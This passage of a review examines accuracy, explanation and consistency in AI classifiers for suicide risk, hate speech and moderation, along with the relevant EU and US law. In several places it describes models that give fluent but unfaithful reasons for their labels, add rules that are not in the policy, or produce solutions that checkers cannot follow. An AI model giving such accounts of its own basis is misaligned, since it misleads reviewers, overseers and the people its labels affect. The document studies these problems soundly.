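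van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much longer to think. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days hearing expert witnesses and debating. The jurors then voted by secret ballot on which of three imaginary systems to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, recruiting staff, and a criminal justice decision that depended on the risk of reoffending.

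| System (votes out of 36) | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The gap between health care and criminal justice is too large to dismiss, even with so few jurors. The recruitment result is less reliable, because 14 of the 20 votes for the middle system came from Coventry, while Manchester's jurors split evenly across all three systems. The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. On health care, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. On the other two decisions, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but from no one whom such a system had judged.

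### Later surveys that seem to disagree

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries, and 70% of those who answered the question preferred an explainable AI to a more accurate one they could not follow. In Singapore, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) asked 596 people to choose repeatedly between imaginary hospital systems that differed in six features. Explainability accounted for 27.7% of the features' total influence on those choices, and the quality of the system's suggestions for about 9%. Both results look like the opposite of the juries' verdict on health care.

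Much of the disagreement probably comes from the options the researchers offered. Busch and colleagues contrasted "a high degree of accuracy" with "a higher accuracy" without saying how much higher. In the earlier example of a service screening 10,000 people, 200 of them at risk, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 91% would find two more people, while raising it from 50% to 90% would find 80 more. Someone could sensibly give up the first improvement for an explanation but insist on the second. In Singapore, every system on offer was at least as good as a doctor, but the explanations ranged from doctor-like to none at all, so respondents had more to lose by compromising on explanation than on accuracy.

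People give performance more weight when the options include an AI that performs badly. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits about a rash, with an AI that ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. Moving from the worst AI to the best raised the chance that someone would choose a visit by 32.5 percentage points, while having a clinician present raised it by 18.4. They did not test explanations.

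The same caution applies to the broadest review so far. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies that used choices of this kind and found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 applications, including diagnosing and managing depression. But fewer than half of the studies included explainability, so effectiveness often ranked first without being compared with it. Even in health care, opinion may be more divided than the juries suggest. *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* describes German focus groups in which roughly equal numbers accepted and rejected a black box with proven superior performance.

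People also disagree about which errors are worse. When Busch and colleagues asked patients to choose, 46.5% preferred an AI that rarely misses a diagnosis but often raises false alarms, while 36.3% preferred one that rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. Putting accuracy first therefore doesn't settle which of two models to use.

### Why the setting matters

In the health scenarios, the jurors thought that patients mainly needed the right answer quickly. Some compared a patient matched with a kidney to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order in which the balls were drawn. But they thought a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one in rehabilitation. Jurors also doubted that recruitment has a single right answer, and they worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than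 in stroke diagnosis.

Preferences over other trade-offs also vary by setting. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) asked 777 Americans to weigh accuracy, fairness, privacy and security in prison sentencing, hiring, medical insurance and mortgages, and found that their priorities depended on the decision. The study did not ask about explanations, but participants regarded an unfair outcome as a failure of accuracy. For some of the public, then, "accuracy" includes fairness, which is part of what explanations are supposed to protect.

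Judging suicide risk resembles both groups of decisions. A missed case can be fatal, as with a stroke, but as in criminal justice, the label is also a prediction about what someone will do, may rest on skewed records, and can lead to confinement. A user whose post a platform removes for hate speech is more like the job applicant, since the user may want to reword the post or contest the decision. None of these studies covered suicide risk, grooming or hate speech, and it would be a mistake to apply the stroke result to suicide risk just because clinicians handle both.

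### What a preference can justify

Surveys and juries are good evidence of people's values, such as which errors they would rather live with and when they feel they are owed a reason, but poor evidence of the effects of explanations. A juror's belief that an explanation will help people spot bias is a prediction that experiments can test.

The surveys also can't establish how much accuracy people would trade for an explanation. The accuracy levels shown to the juries were chosen to give clear options, not to match real systems, and people may misread such figures. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* raises doubts that participants understood what a phrase like "20% more likely to be misclassified" would mean in practice, and reports a second experiment that used absolute numbers. Zhang and colleagues add that none of the experiments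 they reviewed checked stated preferences against real choices.

Most of these studies also let participants assume that the explanation would be true. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans about this more directly. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, more than half rated truthful explanations of the AI's decision process as essential or very desirable. Survey respondents who want explanations have therefore probably not agreed to give up accuracy for a persuasive paragraph that may have little to do with the label.

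van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation in all circumstances. That seems reasonable as a default, but a majority vote is a weak argument for denying an explanation to the few people whom a system labels wrongly. Most respondents can easily imagine needing a diagnosis, and probably fewer imagine that software has mistaken them for a threat.

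### The right to explanation in European data protection law

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

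According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the ruling requires the company to describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used, but does not require it to hand over its algorithm. If the company thinks this description would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which will balance the interests on each side. The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. For a suspended account, that could mean telling the user that the software would not have flagged them without one particular message.

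The ruling in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) calls for the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a fluent but unfaithful explanation would not satisfy it. An authority can also test a claim that the outcome would have been different without a certain message, by removing the message and running the model again. Checking was part of the dispute, since the judgment's headnote lists verifying the accuracy of the information provided among its subjects. In practice, though, a customer who receives a convincing letter may never suspect that it needs checking.

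The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, notes that under a 2023 ruling a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. By analogy, an insider-threat score might count if managers nearly always act on it, but a suicide flag that a counsellor reviews independently probably would not.

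### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers some decisions that people make with a machine's help, but its strictest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. These include monitoring workers' behaviour, assessing for the police whether someone will offend, using lie detectors in police work, and sorting emergency calls. The list does not include ordinary content moderation, and it does not clearly cover a chatbot company's own check for suicidal users.

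For high-risk systems, the Act contains separate requirements for accuracy and for explanation:

- **Accuracy and consistency (Article 15).** A system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The Act gives no minimum figure, and it does not expressly require that a reworded message get the same label or the same reasons.
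- **Transparency (Article 13).** The organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.
- **Individual explanation (Article 86).** Someone whom a decision seriously affects can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

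In December 2026, the first three duties did not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment and law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives two years, and the later one, 2028, is for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear whether Article 86 already applied, because it is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

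Unfaithful reasons are hard to reconcile with Articles 13 and 14, because an analyst who believes them will misinterpret the output and misunderstand the system's limits. But the Act doesn't use the concept of faithfulness or prescribe a test for it, so a provider could supply persuasive explanations in good faith without checking them. Article 86 leaves a wider gap. If a model's invented reasons convince an analyst to suspend an employee, those reasons are the main elements of the analyst's decision. The employee could receive a truthful account of that decision and still not learn what made the software raise the alarm.

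### Reasons for removing a post

Moderation falls under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account for illegal or prohibited content must generally send the user a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must name the law or platform rule that the content broke, explain how the content broke it, give the facts it relied on, and disclose any use of automated tools. The statement must be specific enough for the user to contest the decision. Large platforms also cannot rely on automation alone to decide complaints.

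The Act also requires most platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but again sets no minimum. It requires a statement of reasons for restrictions on content and accounts, so a platform that only shows a helpline number to a user it considers suicidal does not have to give one.

A fluent but unfaithful explanation could often withstand a user's challenge, even though "the facts relied on", taken literally, would rule out reasons that played no part in the decision. The user can contest only whether the post broke the rule. If the statement quotes a slur that is in the post and cites a rule that prohibits it, the removal stands even if the model reacted to the name of the user's football club.

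### Clinical software in the United States

In American law, a reviewable explanation can help software avoid regulation as a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts certain decision-support software from this regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets several conditions. One is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, but this condition is in the statute itself. Software that fails it counts as a medical device, and depending on the risk, its maker may have to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. The exemption covers only tools for professionals, so a chatbot that assesses its users directly cannot qualify.

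Whether unfaithful reasons meet the condition depends on what "basis" means. Suppose a tool labels a patient "high risk" and cites a suicide attempt last year, a recent discharge from hospital and a note about hopelessness, but the label actually came from the name of the clinic at the top of the file. If "basis" means facts that could support the recommendation, the condition is arguably met for this patient, because a psychiatrist can check all three facts and decide whether they justify concern. If it means whatever produced the recommendation, the psychiatrist hasn't reviewed the basis, and has no warning that the tool may label an equally ill patient from another clinic "low risk". If the tool had cited a suicide attempt that never happened, the error would be easier to catch, because the patient's record would contradict it.

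## Does making a model give reasons cost accuracy or improve it?

A platform that has to give its users reasons will want to know whether asking a model for them makes its labels less accurate. The comparison by Pinzuti and colleagues could not show this because none of their models gave reasons. In other studies, the effect on accuracy depends on when the model writes its reasons, whether it was trained on explanations, and how many false alarms the service can tolerate.

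### Four set-ups

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. The reasons it writes can therefore affect the label only if they come first.

If the prompt asks for a *label alone*, the model reads the post and directly outputs "at risk" or "not at risk". Developers can also use the probability that the model gave to "at risk" as a score.

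With *reasons before the label*, the model might first write that the person has given away a pet, and that sudden calm can follow a decision to die. The label then depends on those sentences as well as the post. Writing them gives the model more computation and may help it connect two details it would otherwise have missed. But if the first sentence misreads the post, the later ones may build on the mistake.

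With *reasons after the label*, the explanation can't affect the label because the model has already produced it, though asking for an explanation in the prompt could still shift the label slightly. If the label is wrong, the model will probably write an explanation that supports it.

*Training on explanations* changes the model's parameters. Developers fine-tune the model on examples that pair each label with an explanation. This could make it more accurate even if it afterwards outputs only labels, without reasons.

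### Training on real and scrambled explanations

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Some copies of the model learned from the scores alone, and others from scores with explanations. The copies trained with explanations did better in all 18 combinations of dataset and rated quality, and explanations of 25 to 50 words produced most of the gain.

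The team then replaced the explanations with random words. The table gives the error in rating naturalness, averaged over the seven test sets.

| Text paired with each score in training | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words taken from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words taken from explanations of the same score | 0.0150 |
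| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Words taken from the explanations gave about half of the improvement, even though their random order left no argument to follow. Dictionary words gave about a fifth, and on some test sets they gave none. Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words work as *regularisation*, noise that keeps a model from memorising quirks of its training examples. The copies trained on scores alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data. The vocabulary may also help, since a word like "repetitive" hints at what the raters were looking for even when the words are out of order.

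Real explanations clearly did best, so the content of the reasons accounts for part of the improvement. But if a suicide-risk classifier improves after training on clinicians' explanations, that is weak evidence that it has learned to reason like a clinician.

The team made the scores by averaging ratings from three language models, one of them closely related to the model they were training, so a lower error mostly means closer agreement with those three. The error also fell from 0.0175 to 0.0117 on 500 conversations that human experts had rated, although these were clear cases on which two experts had agreed completely.

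In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) added explanations written by four LLMs to the text that the classifier reads. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was to decide whether medical evidence supports a health claim.

| Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Sentence pairs | Health claims |
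|---|---|---|
| Four small models, fine-tuned with the explanations | +8 to +19 | +4 to +7 |
| Three LLMs, given the explanations in the prompt | −16 to −7 | −8 to +5 |

Explanations helped the LLMs only on health claims, and only when Llama 3 wrote them. Dhaini and colleagues suspect that the explanations conflicted with the reasoning of the LLMs, which had not been trained to use them. The explanations may have helped the small models partly because a much larger model had already done some of the task. The team told the models writing the explanations not to hint at the answer, but a good explanation can reveal it anyway.

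Dhaini and colleagues also tried explanations picked at random from the dataset, which did worse than the real ones. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' result with scrambled words, where real explanations also did better. Dhaini and colleagues' classifiers read the explanation while choosing a label, so an explanation from another case can mislead them, whereas Shah and colleagues used random words only in training.

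Neither study covered a sensitive behavioural category, but an older one did. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022) reports that BERT, a small language model, detected hate speech better when it was trained to predict human annotators' rationales before being trained to label hate speech. It is an open question whether jumbled rationales would have helped BERT too.

### When false alarms must be rare

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested the same models with and without giving reasons before the label. The two tasks were detecting unsafe text in chatbot conversations and detecting answers that their source material does not support. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, by up to 11.1% for fine-tuned models.

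The team then set a strict limit, allowing each model to flag at most 1% of the safe texts. Under that limit, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety found 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. If those rates held for the earlier example of 10,000 people, 200 of them at risk, the counts would be:

| | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
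|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, default threshold | 154 | 1,499 | 9% |
| With reasoning, 1% limit | 28 | 98 | 22% |
| Without reasoning, 1% limit | 80 | 98 | 45% |

A 1% limit on the false positive rate is not especially strict for this kind of work. If 0.15% of users are at risk, it allows about 100 false alarms for every 15 people who need help.

Reasoning does badly here because it makes the model about as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. By default, the model flags a text if it gives "unsafe" a probability above 0.5, and developers who want fewer false alarms raise that threshold. This works well only if wrong flags tend to have lower scores than right ones. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the model was right or wrong. In one case, the probability it gave "unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 0.09 to 0.99 during the reasoning.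 A threshold high enough to exclude mistakes like that also excludes most of the true cases. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the model was less certain when it was wrong.

Average accuracy does not show this because it records only which side of 0.5 a text's score falls on. A harmless text whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.99 counts as one error both times. Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. About half the texts in several of the test sets are unsafe, so finding more of them can make up for many false alarms, which it could not do if unsafe texts were rare.

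The pattern has exceptions. On one set of questions about Covid, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers under the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without it, because its reasoning produced few false alarms there. Averaging the scores from both modes raised this to 79.2%. Across the datasets for this task, the average generally matched or beat the better mode, but it requires running the model twice.

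Asking for certainty in the prompt helped less. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain nearly doubled the share of unsafe texts it found on one dataset, from 21.5% to 40.1%, but reasoning still did worse overall. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worse than reading the probabilities, and on several datasets it found no unsafe texts under the 1% limit. Reviewers therefore have little reason to rely on a figure like "95% confident" in a model's explanation.

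The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle uncertainty better. The gap also narrowed when the team allowed a false alarm rate of 3% or 5%. A crisis line with enough staff to read many false alarms might reasonably prefer the model that reasons, while a platform that suspends accounts automatically probably should not. Either can repeat the test on its own messages at the threshold it plans to use.

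### A classifier that reasons from a written policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that anyone can download. A developer gives it a written policy and a piece of content, and it reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a decision. A traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that changing the policy means retraining a traditional classifier, whereas with the new model a developer can edit the policy text.

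The table shows results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first column, a model gets credit for a text only if it applies every one of several policies correctly. The other columns give the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

| Model | All policies right | OpenAI moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
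|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training on applying policies) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Every model in the table reasons, so the scores cannot show whether reasoning lowers or raises accuracy. Training for this task improved the scores a good deal, but even the best model got all the policies right for only about half of the texts.

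There are no published figures for the more important comparison, between a model that gives reasons and a classifier trained for the specific task. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for complex risks. A platform with a settled hate speech policy and years of moderators' decisions might therefore lose some accuracy by choosing gpt-oss-safeguard for its explanations. A small forum with a new rule lacks the examples to train such a classifier. The explanations also need to be read with caution, because the model's reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy.

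The model was still in use in 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offered ready-made policies for it on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. *PolicyGuard* (2026), published in August, describes a tool that uses the 20b version as its main classifier to stop confidential data from leaking through coding assistants.

However, a model can follow a written policy without writing out its reasons. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that takes a question about a piece of content, such as whether it breaks a given rule, and returns a single score. It reached an F1 of 91.3% on its developers' own test of detailed categories, which is different from OpenAI's test. A developer can edit its rules as easily as those of gpt-oss-safeguard, but a user whose post it flags gets only a score, without an explanation.

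### What reasons cost to run

In *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, Zhao and Abdi (2026) argue that written reasons cost too much for a platform that screens hate speech in bulk. They don't measure the extra cost, but token counts give a rough idea of it. A label takes one or two tokens. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found that 12 models' reasoning on mathematics, science and law-school problems averaged between 686 and 5,716 tokens, depending on the model. Reasoning about a short post would probably be much shorter, but even at 100 tokens per post, a million posts a day would take 100 million tokens, compared with one or two million for the labels.

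Zhao and Abdi propose learning about a classifier from its labels alone. They borrow a theory from economics in which attention has a price, and treat the model as if it chose labels to maximise

E[U(A, V)] − λ · I(V; A)

V is what the post appears to be after someone has garbled its spelling, A is the label, and U is the reward for a correct label. I measures how much the label depends on V, and λ is the penalty for each unit of I. A model with a high λ behaves as if it made little use of the text.

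In one experiment, researchers garbled hate speech posts by increasing amounts and recorded the labels from four commercial models. GPT-5.2 labelled 11% of the hateful posts as harmless when the text was intact and 79% when every word was garbled. This is a useful finding, and it required only labels, not written reasons. The estimates of λ seem to add less because, with the reward held equal for all models, a higher λ just restates lower accuracy. λ also can't be used to explain to a user why the platform removed a particular post.

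An accurate model may still be too slow to be practical. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on screening images, points out that a check often has to finish before an upload can go through.

One way to reduce the computing needed is to write reasons for only some of the messages. For self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to catch as many relevant messages as possible, then has its Safety Reasoner review those. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all the computing power in some of OpenAI's product launches. In the example of 10,000 people, the classifier flagged 670, so explaining only those cases would cut the number of explanations by 93%.

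This saving comes with more missed cases, because the 20 people whom the small classifier missed never reach the reasoning model. If the reasoning model then confirms 90% of the 180 true cases it receives, 162 remain, and the sensitivity of the whole system drops from 90% to 81%. A service that puts a label-only classifier first should therefore set its threshold low and use the second model to remove false alarms. If the model instead writes its reasons after the label, the service can request them only when needed, without removing anyone from the list.

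### Training for the right answer alone

Pursuing accuracy can also make a model's reasons worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model of the GPT-4 generation on primary-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate as the training went on. They did worst on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

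The remedy was a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and, in a separate role, incorrect solutions that it also accepted. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest incorrect solutions. People could check the solutions the large model wrote in the first role as easily as before any of this training, but the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80% respectively. This loss is called the *legibility tax*.

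Newer models show a similar but weaker tendency. Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models the first part of a strong model's reasoning and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped. OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss-safeguard from this model. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be accurate and also produce reasoning that helps weaker models.

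Kim and Lee think that much of the loss in accuracy comes from making one model do two jobs. They trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer. The solver's accuracy was 57.0%, and it was 56.9% after rewriting, while a single model trained in the older way reached 22.3%. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

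A moderation service could likewise use one model for the label and another for the explanation, with no loss of accuracy in the labels. But Kim and Lee's second model had the first model's full working to rewrite. If a classifier outputs only "at risk", the second model would have to make up reasons from the post and the label.

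## How consistent are the labels, and what does inconsistency do to accuracy?

A language model may label a post "at risk" on one run and "not at risk" on the next. One of those labels has to be wrong, so inconsistency limits how accurate a model can be. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers compare one model's labels across runs, wordings and languages, and they also compare different models' labels on the same text. High agreement on one comparison does not imply high agreement on another. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), two runs of a Llama model on 1,000 texts scored 0.99 out of 1 for agreement, while two different models scored 0.80. Agreement between the models and human crowd workers was lower still.

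The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases that get the same label both times, but it looks high whenever one label is rare. Suppose the screening model from the earlier example flags 670 of 10,000 people in each of two runs, and the runs agree on 95% of people. They disagree on the other 500, so each run flags 250 people that the other doesn't, which is more than a third of its flags. Two runs that each flagged 670 people at random would agree on about 87.5% of people.

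*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here kappa is (0.95 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875), or 0.60, which shows how unstable the flags are better than the raw agreement of 0.95 does. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two runs, and Krippendorff's alpha, which the empathy study used, also works for ratings on a scale.

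How consistent a model appears depends on the measure. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports five runs each of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the therapy task of identifying distorted patterns of thinking in a text. At its most consistent setting, GPT-4 gave over 90% of the texts at least one label that appeared in all five runs, but its Fleiss' kappa was 0.78. GPT-4o's kappa was between 0.52 and 0.63.

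### The limit on accuracy

Suppose that a task has two labels and that each independent run gets a certain case right with probability q. Two runs agree if both are right, which has probability q², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². (With only two labels, two wrong answers must be the same.) The probability of agreement is therefore

a = q² + (1 − q)²

Multiplying this out gives 2a − 1 = (2q − 1)², and solving for q gives two answers:

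q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2  or  q = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two runs agree 82% of the time, then a is 0.82, 2a − 1 is 0.64, and the square root of that is 0.8, so q is either 0.90 or 0.10. The highest accuracy that this level of agreement allows is 0.90.

| Agreement between two runs | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 94.7% |
| 82% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 81.6% |
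| 50% | 50.0% |

Some posts are harder than others, so q varies from post to post, but the limit still holds for the averages. For each post, 2a − 1 equals (2q − 1)². The average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, so the average of 2q − 1 cannot exceed √(2a − 1), where a is now the average agreement.

A model reaches the limit only if every case is equally hard. If it always gives the same label to 64% of cases and in effect tosses a coin for the other 36%, its runs again agree 82% of the time, but its accuracy cannot exceed 82%. Real models seem closer to this pattern. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models that choose the better of two answers, and on average about 14% of their verdicts changed. Many questions produced the same verdict every time, while others came close to a coin toss. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026),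 a grading model changed its verdict only on cases to which it gave an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Neither task is behavioural classification, but if suicide-risk models behave similarly, the accuracy limits in the table are too high for them.

The formula assumes independent runs of one model, so it doesn't apply if a developer fixes the random seed, because the second run may then copy the first. When two different models or two wordings of the instructions produce different labels for the same item, at least one label is wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus half the disagreement rate. For example, two moderation systems that disagree on 18% of posts cannot average more than 91% accuracy.

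High accuracy requires consistency, but consistency does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy. A model that swapped the two labels in every case would be perfectly consistent and have zero accuracy.

The overall limit is also uninformative when true cases are rare. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of flagging each of the 200 people at risk and correctly leaves the other 9,800 unflagged. Two runs would agree on about 99% of people, yet each would find only about half of those at risk. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring agreement on the true cases alone, where the same formula gives a limit on sensitivity.

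In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 fell well below that limit when selecting papers for a literature review. Two identical runs agreed on 91.7% of 1,131 papers. Of the 316 papers that belonged in the review, the runs agreed on 287, which limits sensitivity to about 95%. Actual sensitivity was about 83% in both runs, mainly because both missed the same 40 papers. Comparing the runs revealed the 29 disagreements but could not reveal these shared errors. Keeping every paper that either run selected would have raised sensitivity to 87%, but would have left 55 more papers to read than the first run alone.

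Services sometimes run a model three times and take the majority label. This makes the labels more consistent, but it improves accuracy only in cases that the model usually gets right. If the model has a 90% chance of labelling a case correctly on each run, the majority label is right 97% of the time, but if that chance is 40%, the figure drops to 35%, so voting gives the wrong label more often than a single run would.

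### Repeated runs

Developers can reduce randomness by setting a model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token. Labels can still change between runs, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) cites earlier studies in which between 2% and 12% of labels changed, depending on the model and task.

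*Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (Wen, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test to mental health screening. The researchers ran five models five times each on 1,000 messages, half from counselling websites and half from cheerful everyday conversations. GPT-4 and GPT-4o averaged 99.5% accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo 97.6%, and Llama 3 and the smaller Solar 95.2%. The researchers measured consistency by how much each model's overall accuracy varied across its runs. Llama 3 was the most consistent, though it made about nine times as many errors as GPT-4o.

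That measure does not count changed labels, so a model could make 48 errors in every run but on different messages each time. Llama 3 probably made nearly the same mistakes in each run. Its published average and spread fit runs with 47 or 48 errors each, but if the errors had fallen on random messages, the number would typically have varied by about seven.

Even those mistakes depended on how the team submitted the messages. Llama 3 correctly labelled all of its few false alarms when the team resubmitted them through a web interface, and GPT-4o did the same with all the sensitive messages it had missed. A consistency test should therefore use the same software as the live service.

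The accuracies are also high partly because the test was easy. Cheerful conversation is easy to tell apart from requests for counselling, and the instructions counted sentences of more than 30 words as sensitive. A post about giving away a dog and feeling calm would be much harder to classify.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a clearer case of consistent failure. On about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful, changing the random seed hardly affected the models' error rates. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, was right only 54% of the time and flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B was just as consistent but erred in the opposite direction, missing 54% of the harmful items, so a platform that tested only for repeatability would not have detected either model's problem.

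### Reworded instructions

Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether a *codebook*, the written guide that tells human annotators how to label texts, can be used as a prompt for a model. The texts were messages between players in economics experiments. One task was to spot promises, and two were to rate how many steps ahead a player was thinking. The table shows how often GPT 5.4 and Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough for a home computer, gave the label that two human annotators had agreed on.

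| Model and instructions | Promises | Strategy, first game | Strategy, second set of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, one-line definitions | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT 5.4, full codebook with examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one-line definitions | 64.1% | 53.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, full codebook with examples | 78.5% | 82.8% | 68.2% |

Presentation also mattered less when the instructions were more detailed. With one-line definitions, changing the prompt's layout, such as from bullet points to prose, significantly changed Qwen 9B's accuracy in 6 of 12 comparisons and GPT 5.4's in 3. With the full codebook (but no examples), those numbers fell to 0 and 1. Paraphrasing the full codebook changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for all four models in the study. A platform that wants stable labels should probably spend its time defining its categories in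 detail rather than polishing the prompt's wording.

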